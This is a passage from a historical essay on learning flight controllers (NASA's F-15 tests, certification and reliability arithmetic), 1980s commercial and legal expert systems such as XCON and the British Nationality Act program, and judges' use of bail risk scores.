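The network helped most with the canard failure. In formation flight, pilot A gave the aircraft the same ratings as when it was undamaged and called its response "very predictable". The results were mixed with a frozen stabilator. The aircraft tended to roll or yaw when the pilot only wanted to pitch. Pilot A thought the network reduced this, but pilot B found it "worse and far more noticeable" with the network on, at least when the stabilator had frozen at trim. Both pilots reported more oscillation in some tests.

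NASA had challenged the team to improve handling by one full level, where ratings of 1 to 3 count as Level 1 and 4 to 6 as Level 2. With the stabilator frozen at trim, Pilot A's ratings improved by a full level for moving the sight onto the target, but not for holding it there. In formation flying, he gave the same failure Level 2 ratings on one flight, but an unrelated fault ended that flight before he could try the network. On the next flight, he gave it Level 1 ratings with the network off, and the network did not improve them.

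Bomben and colleagues found it hard to tell how much the network had contributed, because the conventional part of the controller already handled the failures fairly well. The canard failures were also milder than the simulation had predicted, and the pilots adapted to the frozen stabilator better than the team had expected. The network did no harm when nothing was wrong with the aircraft. But the system had needed a lot of tuning to work throughout the planned range of speeds and altitudes, which, the team admitted, "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure".

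### The limiter and the conventional backup

The network ran on an experimental computer with no duplicate, so the engineers had to prepare for a sudden, extreme command from it. Their first safeguard switched to the conventional control laws whenever acceleration, roll rate or another measurement left a set range. In a simulation of a runaway pitch-up command, this safeguard acted at 6 g, or six times the force of gravity, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g.

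The engineers then added what they called a floating limiter. It set upper and lower bounds around the network's current command, and the network could change its command at any speed between them. The bounds moved slowly, to allow for the lasting correction that a jammed surface needs. If the command reached a bound, the limiter held it there and stopped the network from learning. If the command stayed at the bound for a fraction of a second, the conventional controller took over. The same runaway command now produced a peak of only about 2.3 g.

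Larson and colleagues also simulated a runaway command at every half-second of each planned maneuver, so a 20-second maneuver required 40 runs. If any run put more than 80% of the design load on part of the airframe, the team did not fly that test unless further analysis with recorded pilot inputs cleared it.

These precautions made the experiment acceptable, but they would have been less useful in a real emergency. The damage to the F-15 was only simulated, so switching off the research system gave the pilot a healthy aircraft again. On an aircraft with real damage, the conventional controller might not cope, which is the reason for having an adaptive one. In *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a study for the FAA, Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016) warned that there may be no backup if the adaptive controller becomes unstable.

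### What certification demands

Developers of flight software in the United States follow DO-178B, an industry guideline that the FAA endorses, or its successor, DO-178C. They have to state exactly what the software should do, plan the tests before writing any code, and show that the finished program meets every requirement and does nothing unintended. According to *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, a report by Rockwell Collins and SIFT, civil certification is based on the idea that developers must completely specify and verify a system's correct behavior before anyone operates it.

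Wilkinson and colleagues pointed out that the settings of a controller that learns in flight can take infinitely many values, even within a narrow range, so testers cannot check them all. For many tests, they also cannot say what the right output would be, because it depends on what the controller has learned so far.

Jacklin reviewed 25 items that DO-178B asks for and judged six harder to provide for an adaptive controller than for ordinary software, including the performance requirements, the verification plan and the test cases. The other 19, such as the source code and the problem reports, were no harder. Some developers argued that existing methods could satisfy the whole guideline. Jacklin replied that they could certainly write the documents, but that DO-178B gave no measure of whether the plans in them were good enough, and that there was no earlier approval to compare them with.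 The first applicant would have had to help create the standard for its own approval.

Mathematical proofs could supply only part of the missing evidence. To prove that a controller is stable, engineers usually look for a quantity, called a Lyapunov function, that is positive whenever the aircraft is away from the desired state and never increases over time, like the height of a ball that can roll down into a bowl but not climb out. Jacklin saw two weaknesses in such proofs. They need a mathematical model of the aircraft, which may be wrong after the aircraft is damaged, and they don't show how quickly the controller will recover, which matters when a pilot has only a few seconds.

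Even the usual protection against software faults was hard to apply. Under DO-178B, the preferred method is to have two programs calculate the same answer in different ways, so that a mismatch reveals an error. But two learning controllers could reach the same end state by different routes, and their outputs could differ along the way without either being faulty.

### Three billion hours

Flying the controller for long enough might seem a way around these problems, since a good record would be evidence whether or not anyone understood the software. But the record would have to be extremely long. If failures happen at a constant rate of *p* per hour, the chance of flying *t* hours without one is e^(−*pt*). To conclude with confidence 1 − α that the true rate is below *p*, testers need this chance to be no more than α. Setting e^(−*pt*) equal to α gives

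*t* = ln(1/α) / *p*.

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is about 3. Showing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours therefore takes about three billion hours without a failure. One aircraft flying day and night would need about 340,000 years, and a thousand aircraft would need about 340 years. A single failure during the test would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours.

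The limit usually quoted for catastrophic failures in civil airliners is one per billion flight hours, which is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, noted that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with this failure rate would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. An airliner also has many critical systems, and each adds to the risk.

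In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation for an even stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Testers would have to wait more than a million years on average to see one failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Speeding up the tests works only for software that seldom has to respond. Sixteen days of rapid testing could show that a program handling one input a month meets the target, but a flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second.

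Fixing faults as they appear does not shorten the wait enough either. Butler and Finelli projected how the failure rates of six programs from an earlier experiment would keep falling as programmers removed bugs. They estimated that just finding the last bug that had to be removed for a program to meet the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explained that the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In one military-style command and control system, nearly twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to rule that out seems to be another long run without failures.

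All these figures assume that the chance of failure stays constant. According to Butler and Finelli, a system needs even more testing if its chance of failure changes over time. A learning controller may well be such a system, because hours flown with one set of weights are weak evidence of how the controller will behave with another.

Ordinary flight software could not pass such a test either, so the arithmetic alone does not explain why regulators rejected learning controllers. Littlewood and Strigini mention that the one-in-a-billion limit for airliners excludes software faults. For conventional software, regulators rely instead on evidence about how developers specified, wrote and checked it. That evidence is weaker for a controller that learns in flight, and testing cannot make up for the loss. Wilkinson and colleagues recommended relying more on mathematical analysis, and machine-checked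 proof may be another way to establish trust.

### Networks frozen before flight

Certification is much less of an obstacle for a network that stops learning before takeoff. Wilkinson and colleagues describe one that Goodrich and Barron Associates developed to measure fuel. Aircraft fuel tanks have irregular shapes, so no simple formula can convert sensor readings into an amount of fuel, and the usual solution is a very large lookup table. Goodrich and Barron trained a network on data from a detailed simulation of the fuel system, checked it on separate data and then fixed its weights. They also showed mathematically that its output could not swing wildly between the points they had tested. The frozen network needed far less computing power than the table and raised much the same safety concerns as the table did.

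Freezing a network makes its behavior repeatable, but not necessarily correct. Wilkinson and colleagues also wanted evidence that the training data represented the intended behavior completely and correctly. The hospital records used to train the pneumonia networks did not represent it that way.

Recent guidance still favors systems that leave people in charge or stop learning before use. Konatala, Müller and colleagues noted in *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (2024) that guidelines from the European regulator, EASA, covered machine learning that assists people or works with them, but not more autonomous systems. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE started their joint standard for machine learning in aviation, ARP6983/ED-324, with models that finish training before use.

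Konatala and colleagues had themselves flown a controller that learns in the air on a Cessna Citation II, a small business jet. The controller used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose actions that keep a running penalty low. They call this the first such demonstration on an aircraft of this certification class. The controller continually re-estimated how the aircraft responded to its control surfaces and used that estimate to choose its next small adjustment. To test indirectly whether it could adapt to damage, the pilots lowered the flaps and landing gear. The team checked 11 of the 15 requirements it had set for the controller. The other four included turbulence and engine failure, so 18 years after the F-15 flights there was still little evidence that learning controllers could cope with real damage.

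### Whether aviation needed them

Certification rules are written requirements, so they are stronger evidence of a barrier than anything in the medical cases. Wilkinson and colleagues report that industrial plants and guided missiles, which fall under other rules, have used adaptive systems effectively, while civil aviation has not used them. Jacklin thought that a military operator flying in restricted airspace might tolerate failures that would be unacceptable on a passenger aircraft. This rough comparison suggests that the demand for proof helped keep adaptive systems out of civil aviation, although missiles also differ from passenger aircraft in having no pilot who could take over and no passengers to protect.

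Still, none of these studies describes a manufacturer that applied for approval and was turned down, and manufacturers may have had little reason to apply. In *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, the computer scientist John Rushby was skeptical of the main argument for adaptive control. Its supporters often cited a DC-10 that lost all its hydraulics near Sioux City, leaving the crew to steer with the engines, and a Boeing 737 whose rudder swung to its limit near Pittsburgh. Rushby thought a better airplane was the better solution in both cases. He also doubted that anyone could usefully state in advance what damage a controller should handle, since a broken surface might come off cleanly or be left flapping.

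Past experience gave regulators another reason for caution. Rushby blamed adaptive control for the crash of an X-15 research aircraft that killed its pilot. Jacklin, who wanted to see adaptive controllers certified, warned that a malfunction could make a healthy aircraft impossible to fly. Damaged airliners are rare, but an adaptive controller that is always on could malfunction on any flight. Even if malfunctions were unlikely, they could kill more people than the controller might save.

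The F-15 results do not show that passengers lost much by going without learning controllers. The network's benefits were uneven, and in some tests it made the aircraft harder to fly. But NASA tested only moderate failures on an aircraft whose conventional controller was already good, so a learning controller might help more after severe damage. Konatala and colleagues point out that loss of control in flight remains a leading cause of fatal accidents. Broken parts are only one contributor, along with icing, turbulence and crew errors.

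Rushby did see a use for adaptive control on undamaged aircraft. An untrusted learning controller would fly the aircraft within safe limits, and a simple certified controller would take over whenever the aircraft reached those limits. Regulators would have to trust only the simple controller and the mechanism that switches to it. Airlines could fly more efficiently, and engineers would no longer have to certify as many as 30 sets of gains for one aircraft.

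## Commercial expert systems of the 1980s

A company could start using a program to check its orders or choose its packaging without the regulatory approval an airline needed to carry passengers with a learning flight controller. Many companies did so during the AI funding boom of the 1980s. These systems are a better guide than MYCIN to what usually became of expert systems, because companies built them for daily work.

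### How many lasted

Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, traced by telephone an important group of commercial expert systems listed in a 1987 catalogue. By 1992 about a third were still thriving, but companies had stopped using most of the others. If the rate of loss was constant, about a fifth of the systems still thriving were lost each year.

Gill concluded that poor technical or economic results did not explain these short lives. The most important reasons seemed to be managerial: users did not accept the system, the company could not keep its developers, the move from development to maintenance went badly, or the organization's priorities changed. Only the first reason could be about trust, and users may also reject a program because it is slow or threatens their jobs.

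The figure of one third is hard to judge, because companies also replace ordinary software and there is no obvious rate to compare it with. It may also make expert systems look more successful than they were, because the catalogue listed systems that had been reported as successes and so left out those that failed immediately.

The collapse of the companies that sold AI tools is weaker evidence of disuse than it seems. Analysts had predicted a $4 billion market, and Gill reports that the actual market was about a tenth of that. But a trade newsletter, Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), estimated that several hundred medium-sized and large systems and several thousand smaller ones were in use, even though several vendors had gone out of business. Its editors sold advice to the industry and called their methods "less than scientific". British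 companies seem to have been less interested. *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, a survey of UK organizations, found very little use of the technology, often in routine roles.

### XCON's first thousand mistakes

XCON, first called R1, is the best-known commercial expert system. It planned how to assemble computers at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), an American manufacturer that let customers choose their own components. A typical order for DEC's VAX-11/780 used 90 of about 420 possible components, so most orders were unique. About one order in five lacked a part it needed. Employees called technical editors checked each order and drew the diagrams that technicians used to build the machine. DEC had tried three times to automate this work with conventional programs and failed.

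John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built the first version in about three months. McDermott, in *The Formative Years*, printed one of its rules, which in simplified form runs:

IF the program is fitting circuit boards into a cabinet, the next board connects terminals and has no panel space yet, and a suitable slot is free, THEN check the panel space.

Unlike MYCIN, which worked backwards from the choice of drugs, XCON worked forwards from the customer's order. At each step it applied a rule whose conditions were met, and if several rules qualified, it chose the most specific. A typical order took about 1,000 steps. XCON never had to undo a step, because the components always fit if placed in the right sequence, and its rules contained enough knowledge to find that sequence.

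In the autumn of 1979, DEC tested XCON on its 50 most recent orders. Six experts examined the results, spending eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about one on each of the rest. They found 12 mistakes, so at least 38 of the 50 plans (76%) were correct. McDermott had promised 75%. Ten of the mistakes concerned details finer than those the technical editors normally worked out. The experts expected XCON to do better than people, because people's attention lapses, but they did not check any human plans in the same way. McDermott and a DEC engineer also corrected the program after every ten orders, so the later orders tested an improved version.

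DEC began using XCON in January 1980. The technical editor for the VAX-11/780 supervised the program, checking its diagrams and giving the correct ones to the technicians. When supervisors in DEC's factories thought a plan was wrong, they filled in a problem report.

From May to December 1980 they filed reports on about 40% of orders. This disturbed many people at DEC, who had expected at least 90% of plans to be right. But the reports fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, mistakes in typing in the order, and confusion by the person reporting. Only the first three were faults in the system, and they affected roughly 24% of orders, about the rate of mistakes in the 1979 test.

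XCON went into daily use while getting perhaps a quarter of its orders wrong. DEC could tolerate this because an employee who knew the job could recognize a bad plan before anyone built the machine. Each reported error also showed the maintainers what to fix. According to *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986), DEC still came close to canceling the project three times, because the word "expert" had led people to expect a finished expert from the start.

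XCON added any missing parts to an incomplete order, as its designers had intended. Early on, a factory manager complained to McDermott that this made the plans less useful, because the factory assembled what the customer had ordered and asked about the rest. The team changed XCON to produce a second plan without the additions, which took less than a month of one person's work.

Bobrow and colleagues reported that by 1986 XCON was configuring over 97% of VAX-11 orders. That figure measures how many orders it handled, not how many it got right. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* gives second-hand figures of 95–98% accuracy by then and savings of $25 million a year. Mistakes were expensive for DEC because customers paid only once their machines worked, and a wrong plan could mean waiting for more parts. DEC therefore had a strong reason to measure the program's errors,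 which also gave critics a way to see them fall.

McDermott worried in 1981 that DEC's managers did not realize XCON would always make mistakes. He doubted that a large corporation would be "emotionally prepared" to give much responsibility to a program it knew to be fallible. But DEC gave XCON that responsibility for years. Shadbolt (1989), in *Expert systems*, described XCON as still in use and among the most successful expert systems ever built.

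### The cost of keeping rules up to date

XCON had 250 rules in April 1979 and 750 that September. In *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987), Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported that it had 6,200 rules by 1987 and that about half of them changed every year. That is about 60 rules a week. Some of the changes came from new products, but many did not. Bobrow and colleagues found that about half of 2,500 added rules refined what the program already did, while the rest covered new types of computer or new tasks, such as planning where cabinets should stand.

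DEC set up a group of 12 people to maintain XCON. Most of them knew little about AI, and the group needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon before it could take over. *R1 And Beyond*, an account by DEC employee Polit, called maintenance probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC later trained maintainers with a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship.

People could read each of XCON's rules, but the whole program was still not easy to understand. Soloway and colleagues reported that it performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change, and DEC was rewriting it in a new language. McDermott had met the same problem much earlier. In 1980 he and three colleagues rewrote the program and needed about 500 rules instead of 750, partly because the first version had accumulated many rules where one general rule would do.

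A company that did not pay to keep an expert system up to date could lose it even if its staff trusted it. MYCIN had also gone out of date, but it had no regular users. Mary Kay Cosmetics had a system for choosing packaging that people used regularly. The choice mattered because a container can discolor a product or let it leak. *Death of an expert system* (Vedder, Van Dyke and Prybutok, 2002) describes what happened to the system.

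Before the company had the system, a team from marketing, chemistry, purchasing and other departments met many times over six weeks or more to choose a package. Students at the University of North Texas built a program with just over 40 rules, though one team member had expected it to need 500. The company gave an $11,000 grant for the final version. The program cut about four weeks from the process, and nobody reported a design flaw in any package developed with it. It gave reasons with each recommendation, and every team member left the meeting with a printed copy.

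The team came to trust the program so much that it stopped meeting to design packages and met only to approve the program's proposals. The director of package design ran it alone between meetings. Then he left, and nobody replaced him as the program's advocate. The company had never trained anyone to maintain the program and had dropped contact with the university and the software supplier. When the team needed new rules, nobody could add them, so the staff went back to their old way of working.

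This account comes from the side that built the program, which had reason to blame the company's managers, and it relies on two interviews with people who knew the project. But the team's behavior is good evidence that its members trusted the program, because people who doubted it would hardly have given it most of their work. Mary Kay lost an accurate tool that explained itself because it had no one to maintain it.

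### PROSPECTOR and the molybdenum story

SRI, a research institute in California, built PROSPECTOR to help geologists decide where to look for minerals. The program represented each type of ore deposit as a network of inference rules (Hart, Duda and Einaudi, *PROSPECTOR*, 1978). A geologist entered observations about a site, such as its rocks, chemistry and physical measurements. The program then listed the minerals that might be there, with a probability for each. It calculated the probabilities with Bayes's theorem, like the Leeds program for abdominal pain.

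*Expert systems*, a textbook chapter by Finlay and Dix (2020), credits PROSPECTOR with helping to discover a molybdenum deposit worth $100 million in 1984. This story is a poor basis for judging the program, because the source the chapter cites for PROSPECTOR dates from 1979, five years before the supposed discovery. *PROSPECTOR*, a glossary entry for *Artificial Intelligence: humans at the heart of algorithms*, repeats the claim in nearly the same words, but it is on Dix's own website, so it is not independent support. It also doesn't name the deposit or any company that found it.

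The dollar figure also combines several claims that need separate evidence: that the program identified the right place, that a company drilled there on its advice and found ore, and that the ore was mined at a profit. At most, the story would show that PROSPECTOR made a good prediction, not that exploration companies used the program.

The evidence about PROSPECTOR's predictions is better. In *Can Computer Models Aid Exploration*, Hollister (1983) applied the program to the Island Copper deposit in British Columbia, using only surface data. It clearly identified where the richest primary ore lay, both there and at the other deposits in the test. But geologists already knew these deposits, and matching a known answer is easier than finding ore where nobody has looked, especially if the experts who supplied the program's rules had similar deposits in mind.

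There is little evidence of use. Shadbolt listed six landmark expert systems and noted that four had never got beyond the prototype stage. He described XCON and the mathematics program MACSYMA as being in commercial use, which leaves PROSPECTOR among the four. However, PROSPECTOR's developers removed its geological knowledge and turned the rest into a tool for building other expert systems.

PROSPECTOR's advice was much harder to check than XCON's, though none of this shows that geologists distrusted it. An expert could review one of XCON's plans in about an hour, but a geologist could test a prediction about buried ore only by drilling, the expensive step the program was supposed to guide. A company could have learned little from one success, even a genuine one, about how often later predictions would be right.

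### Eight systems at Nokia

Accounts of expert systems usually describe prototypes or programs in their first months of use. In *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years*, Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2002) looked back at eight systems they had helped develop at the Finnish electronics company Nokia between 1986 and 1990.

| System | Task | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| NICAD | Designing boiler plants | Still in use, through a separate company |
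| RFT | Designing radio circuits | Only the graphical interface still in use |
| Nokia Planner | Planning projects | Passed to another company; later use uncertain |
| CabCon | Designing cables | Mainly experimental use until 1996 |
| DXCON | Configuring telephone exchanges | Used for several hundred deliveries until about 1997 |
| DMG | Finding faults in radio links | In factory use until about 1992 |
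| DXLib | Finding technical documents | Still in use |
| MATIAS | Assessing farm loans | In use at a bank; later use uncertain |

In almost all of these projects, the developers aimed for much more automation than they achieved. Planner could schedule a project by itself, but its users mostly preferred to move the tasks around on the screen. RFT confused the engineers by hiding too many details of several design tools behind one layer of rules. CabCon's rules could not produce a wide enough range of cables, and its users found the proposals clumsy to correct without a graphical interface.

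DXCON did a job much like XCON's and became part of routine work, although some operations took half an hour. Its users mostly adapted an earlier configuration, either their own or a senior expert's. Nokia stopped using it because its business in fixed telephone exchanges shrank, not because of the program's quality or a lack of trust among its users.

Nurminen and colleagues concluded that expert users want to stay in control and to understand a solution before they accept it. This supports the claim that people leave tools unused when they cannot understand them. The loan program MATIAS was an exception. Bank branch staff, who were not specialists in farm loans and had little interest in the program's reasoning, relied on its results "more or less blindly". Most of its few thousand rules came from written policies and regulations, so the bank could compare the rules with the regulations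 even if branch staff never did.

The developers judged their own work and chose their most influential and widely used systems, so they could not compare survivors with a fair sample of failures. Still, they agreed with Gill in one respect, attributing most of the difficulty to upkeep and to fitting the program to its users' work.

### Explanations or output that people can check

In a 1992 survey by Stylianou, Madey and Smith, cited by Nurminen and colleagues, people who built expert systems with commercial tools rated an explanation facility, and the ability to customize it, among the most critical features. Like the physicians' answers to Teach and Shortliffe, these ratings are limited because they record what people wanted rather than what they used. The same respondents ranked backward chaining, MYCIN's method of reasoning, third in importance, but developers at Nokia got poor results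 when they tried if-then rules in several engineering systems.

XCON's history suggests that checking a program's output can give people much of what they expect from explanations. McDermott described supervisors who examined diagrams, and never mentioned them asking the program for its reasons. They could see that a circuit board was in the wrong slot without knowing which rules had put it there. CabCon's users could presumably also recognize an unsuitable cable, but they could not easily fix it, so spotting errors helped them less.

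Being able to check their output probably helped unreliable systems survive their first years, when they made the most mistakes, but it does not explain why some systems lasted and others did not. Mary Kay's team reviewed every proposal before approving it and could read the reasons for it, yet its program fell out of use while XCON was used for years. DEC had 12 people to keep XCON's rules current, whereas Mary Kay had nobody who could add a rule.

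## Legal expert systems and risk scores in court

An expert at DEC could check one of XCON's plans in about an hour, because the parts either fitted or didn't. Legal advice is harder to check, since lawyers can disagree about the right answer until a court decides. Even so, many researchers in the 1980s expected law to be an easy field for expert systems, because so much of it is written rules. Leith (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, recalls the argument that if such programs worked in medicine and mineral exploration, they should work in law too. But part of the earlier programs' reputation was undeserved. Leith quotes a 1985 letter in which the developers of PROSPECTOR, the mineral exploration program, wrote that the story of its hundred-million-dollar success had "no factual basis".

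### One clause of the British Nationality Act

The best-known legal program came from Imperial College London. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, described how they translated most of a 1981 law on citizenship into Prolog, a language in which a program consists of logical rules. Under the law's first clause, a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect is a British citizen if, at the time of birth, the father or mother is a British citizen or settled in the country. In slightly simplified form, the rule for this clause runs:

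IF *x* was born in the UK on date *y*, and *y* is on or after the day the Act took effect, and *x* has a parent who qualifies on date *y*, THEN *x* becomes a British citizen on date *y*.

Under two more rules, a parent qualifies by being a citizen or by being settled in the UK on that date. Like MYCIN, the program worked backwards from the conclusion, and its user could type "why" or "how" to get an explanation. To find out whether Peter, born on 3 May 1983, was a citizen the following January, it asked the user whether he was born in the UK, who his father was, and then where and when the father was born.

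Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in two months without help from a lawyer. Later sections kept forcing her to revise rules she had already written. Under one section, a man is the father only of his legitimate children, and under another, a child can become legitimate when the parents marry. Whether someone is a parent therefore depends on the date, and every rule that mentioned parents had to account for it.

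Abandoned babies caused a subtler problem. The Act presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the UK has a qualifying parent, unless someone shows the contrary. But Prolog treats whatever it cannot prove as false. If nobody knows who the parents are, a simple version of the program cannot prove that either of them qualifies. It concludes that neither does, treats this as proof of the contrary and denies the baby the citizenship the Act was meant to give. The group avoided this by having the program ask the user about the parents' status only if both parents were known.

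The Act also contains vague terms such as "good character". The program assumed that the person met these conditions and included the assumption in its answer, for example that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)* (2022), by the law and computing research project COHUBICOL, points out the weakness of leaving such terms to the user. Only courts and tribunals can settle what the terms mean, so a user who relies on their own reading may get an answer that a court would reject.

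Sergot and colleagues wrote the program to test whether Prolog suited legislation, not for daily use. They chose this Act partly because it was so new that no court decisions had complicated it, and they tried the program on only a few real and imaginary people. Like MYCIN, it is therefore not an example of a tool that users rejected.

### Programs for lawyers and magistrates

Richard Susskind and Phillip Capper designed their Latent Damage System for practicing lawyers. Latent damage is harm that nobody notices at first, such as a crack in a building's foundations, and a 1986 British law set complicated time limits for suing over it. The lawyer answered questions about the case, and the program gave the deadline for suing and explained how it had reached that date. Susskind (2010), in *Legal Informatics*, calls it the first expert system in law to go on sale. He reports that it cut hours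 of research to minutes and that Capper, the Oxford law lecturer whose knowledge it contained, admitted that it often outperformed him.

These claims come from one of the program's developers. Susskind also says the program contained more than two million possible lines of reasoning, which is less than it seems because 21 yes-or-no questions in a row allow 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, sets of answers. He gives no figures for sales or use. The program came free on two floppy disks with a book about it, so even book sales would not show how many lawyers ran it.

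David Bainbridge designed CASE (Computer Assisted Sentencing in Magistrates' Courts) for magistrates, who judge less serious crimes in England and are mostly not lawyers. If a magistrate was considering probation, for example, the program would show the relevant rules, the text of the law and summaries of relevant appeals. The magistrate would still decide what the sentence should achieve. Bainbridge expected that setting out the rules in an orderly way would be enough to improve decisions.

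CASE never got beyond the demonstration stage. Leith doubted that magistrates wanted it, because they trusted their own judgment and technical law did not seem to be the hard part of their work. This is plausible, but Leith inferred it from older research on magistrates' courts and cites no magistrate who tried CASE and turned it down.

### Leith's explanation

Leith, who studied computer science before joining a law school in Belfast, thought that the developers had misunderstood law by assuming it had a settled core that they could write down as rules. He argued that in practice each side in a dispute offers its own reading of the law and the facts. He ridiculed the idea of two lawyers waving printouts at a judge, each claiming to have won according to the computer.

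James Popple, who went on to build a legal expert system, also argued in *Legal Expert Systems* (1990) that a lawyer has little use for a bare answer, even one that many earlier decisions support. A lawyer needs to argue that a helpful earlier case is like the client's, or that an unhelpful one differs in a way that matters legally. Popple preferred the approach of FINDER, a program for disputes over lost property that somebody has found. FINDER identified the most similar earlier case and the most similar case with the opposite result, then listed how each differed from the new one, which gave a lawyer material for both sides of the argument.

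Leith also thought rules were only a small part of what lawyers needed to know. He and John Morison had interviewed barristers, the lawyers who argue cases in British courts, and found that they valued knowledge of procedure more than knowledge of the law itself. One barrister said fancy legal arguments were no help "if the guy is lying", and another thought the success of almost every case depended on the judge. According to Leith, the developers could have learned this by studying what lawyers did all day, but they started from a programming technique and looked for somewhere to apply it. The British government's Alvey Programme, which spent £200 million of public money on advanced computing, rewarded them for doing so.

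Some people also hoped to sell legal advice programs to the public. Leith says these hopes faded quickly, partly because sellers feared liability for bad advice, though he names no product withdrawn for this reason. If sellers were afraid because they could not show how often their programs were right, then the problem was partly a lack of verifiable reliability.

Leith saw these events firsthand, but he was not neutral. He had to revise his dissertation to cover Prolog more fully because one of his examiners favored it. He later found that funders would support little else. Some of his history is also wrong. He writes that MYCIN went unused on hospital wards, but its builders never put it on one. He accuses the Imperial College group of treating counterfactuals as simple if-then statements, but Sergot and colleagues had described them as a serious difficulty. The Act refers to people who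 would have become citizens if they had not died, and the group had to work out separate rules for such cases.

Leith's explanation still counts against the idea that lawyers stayed away because they could not see how the programs reasoned. He thought lawyers could see the rules well enough, but that a list of rules did not help them with their work. *Rationales for the continued development of legal expert systems* instead blames a "suspicious and ill-informed legal fraternity", whereas Leith remembered lawyers as keen supporters for much of the 1980s. Both accounts could be right, since Leith was largely describing law schools, where people could support the idea without having to rely on a program in front of a client.

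### The replies and the programs that found users

Marek Sergot and colleagues had claimed less than Leith suggested. They wrote in 1986 that they were applying rules to individual cases and had not tackled the much harder problem of simulating legal reasoning. Sergot and Robert Kowalski, who led the Imperial College group, developed this distinction in *The Use of Logical Models in Legal Problem Solving* (1990), arguing that a program with one fixed interpretation of a law could help officials with routine administration, but a program for advising citizens should be able to hold several conflicting interpretations. This position agrees with much of Leith's point about disputed law, but still leaves such programs a large area of work where officials need one consistent answer.

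Kowalski conceded in 2001, in a passage that Leith quotes, that logic programming had not fulfilled some of its most ambitious promises. He later argued that it had become the dominant way to represent legal documents in research on AI and law. His argument does not answer Leith's question, which was whether lawyers used the programs.

Susskind accepted from the start that expert systems could not match good lawyers on the hardest cases. He expected them to help with problems that are easy for a specialist but hopelessly difficult for anyone else. He admits that rule-based systems made little commercial progress after the 1980s, but argues that online legal guidance later served the same purpose of spreading scarce expertise. This definition is so broad that expert systems could hardly have failed, because almost any website with legal advice would count as one.

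Programs with ordinary if-then rules did find users, however, mostly in government. SCL's *W(h)ither AI and Law?* (2004), an article for the Society for Computers and Law, describes several:

| Program | What it did |
|---|---|
| SoftLaw's systems | Applied tens of thousands of rules for the Australian government |
| Protection Order Advisory (Idaho) | Helped people without a lawyer apply for protection orders |
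| GetAid (Victoria, Australia) | Assessed who was eligible for legal aid |
| Blue Flag and NextLaw | Gave online advice from London law firms to companies' own lawyers |

According to *A History of AI and Law in 50 papers*, by Bench-Capon, Araszkiewicz and colleagues, SoftLaw adopted key ideas from the research that followed the Nationality Act program. The software company Oracle eventually acquired SoftLaw and sold its technology to governments around the world.

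Most of these programs dealt with law that was complicated but left little room for judgment. People often made mistakes in such work, so a program had much to improve. Bench-Capon's *The Need for Good Old Fashioned AI and Law* cites a British parliamentary report that found a 50% error rate in decisions on one disability benefit, and says that a British program for forecasting pensions greatly reduced errors. These successes do not prove that clerks trusted the programs more than barristers did, because an agency can tell its clerks to use a program, but nobody could order a barrister to consult one.

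A government or a large firm can also pay for upkeep. The law professor Burkhard Schafer, in a talk reported in Legal IT Insider's *AI*, recalled that researchers would encode many legal rules and then Parliament would pass a new one. By then the researchers had moved on, and the remaining staff often could not even operate the program. Mary Kay had lost its packaging program in much the same way.

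### Whether the programs were any good

There is little evidence that the early legal programs did well in a fair test. Nobody compared the Nationality Act program with immigration lawyers. The only evidence for the Latent Damage System is what its developers said about it, and CASE never reached a courtroom. A later project at Imperial College coded 90% of a 600-page British welfare law in two months, but according to Bench-Capon and colleagues, nobody evaluated the result.

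SCL reports that speakers at a 2003 conference called the lack of a method for evaluating legal expert systems a fundamental obstacle to their adoption, and that Susskind had pointed out the need for one in 1987. The early programs could explain their answers, but users had no established way to check how often those answers were right. This fits the view that capable tools need verifiable reliability. Leith's reasons would explain the programs' failure equally well, since even an accurate statement of the rules would have been little help to a barrister whose main concern was whether the client was lying.

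### Judges and risk scores in Kentucky and Virginia

Statistical risk scores became far more common in American courts than expert systems. A risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime, based on what happened to earlier defendants with similar records. The judge still interprets the law. Because courts record both the score and the judge's decision, researchers can measure how often judges follow the score.

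*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, used New York City records to simulate an algorithm deciding whom to jail before trial. It estimated that the algorithm could cut the number of people in jail before trial by up to 42% without any increase in crime.

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the economist and law professor Megan Stevenson studied data on more than a million criminal cases in Kentucky, where a 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score when they set bail. If the score was low or moderate, the judge was supposed to release the defendant without requiring money or give a reason for not doing so. If judges had always followed this default, about 90% of defendants would have gone free without paying. At the first bail decision, judges released only about 29% on those terms, so they imposed stricter terms in roughly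 two thirds of the cases the default covered.

The law initially changed how judges set bail, but it raised the number of people released only slightly, and judges gradually returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crimes by people awaiting trial also increased. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention after accounting for differences in regional trends.

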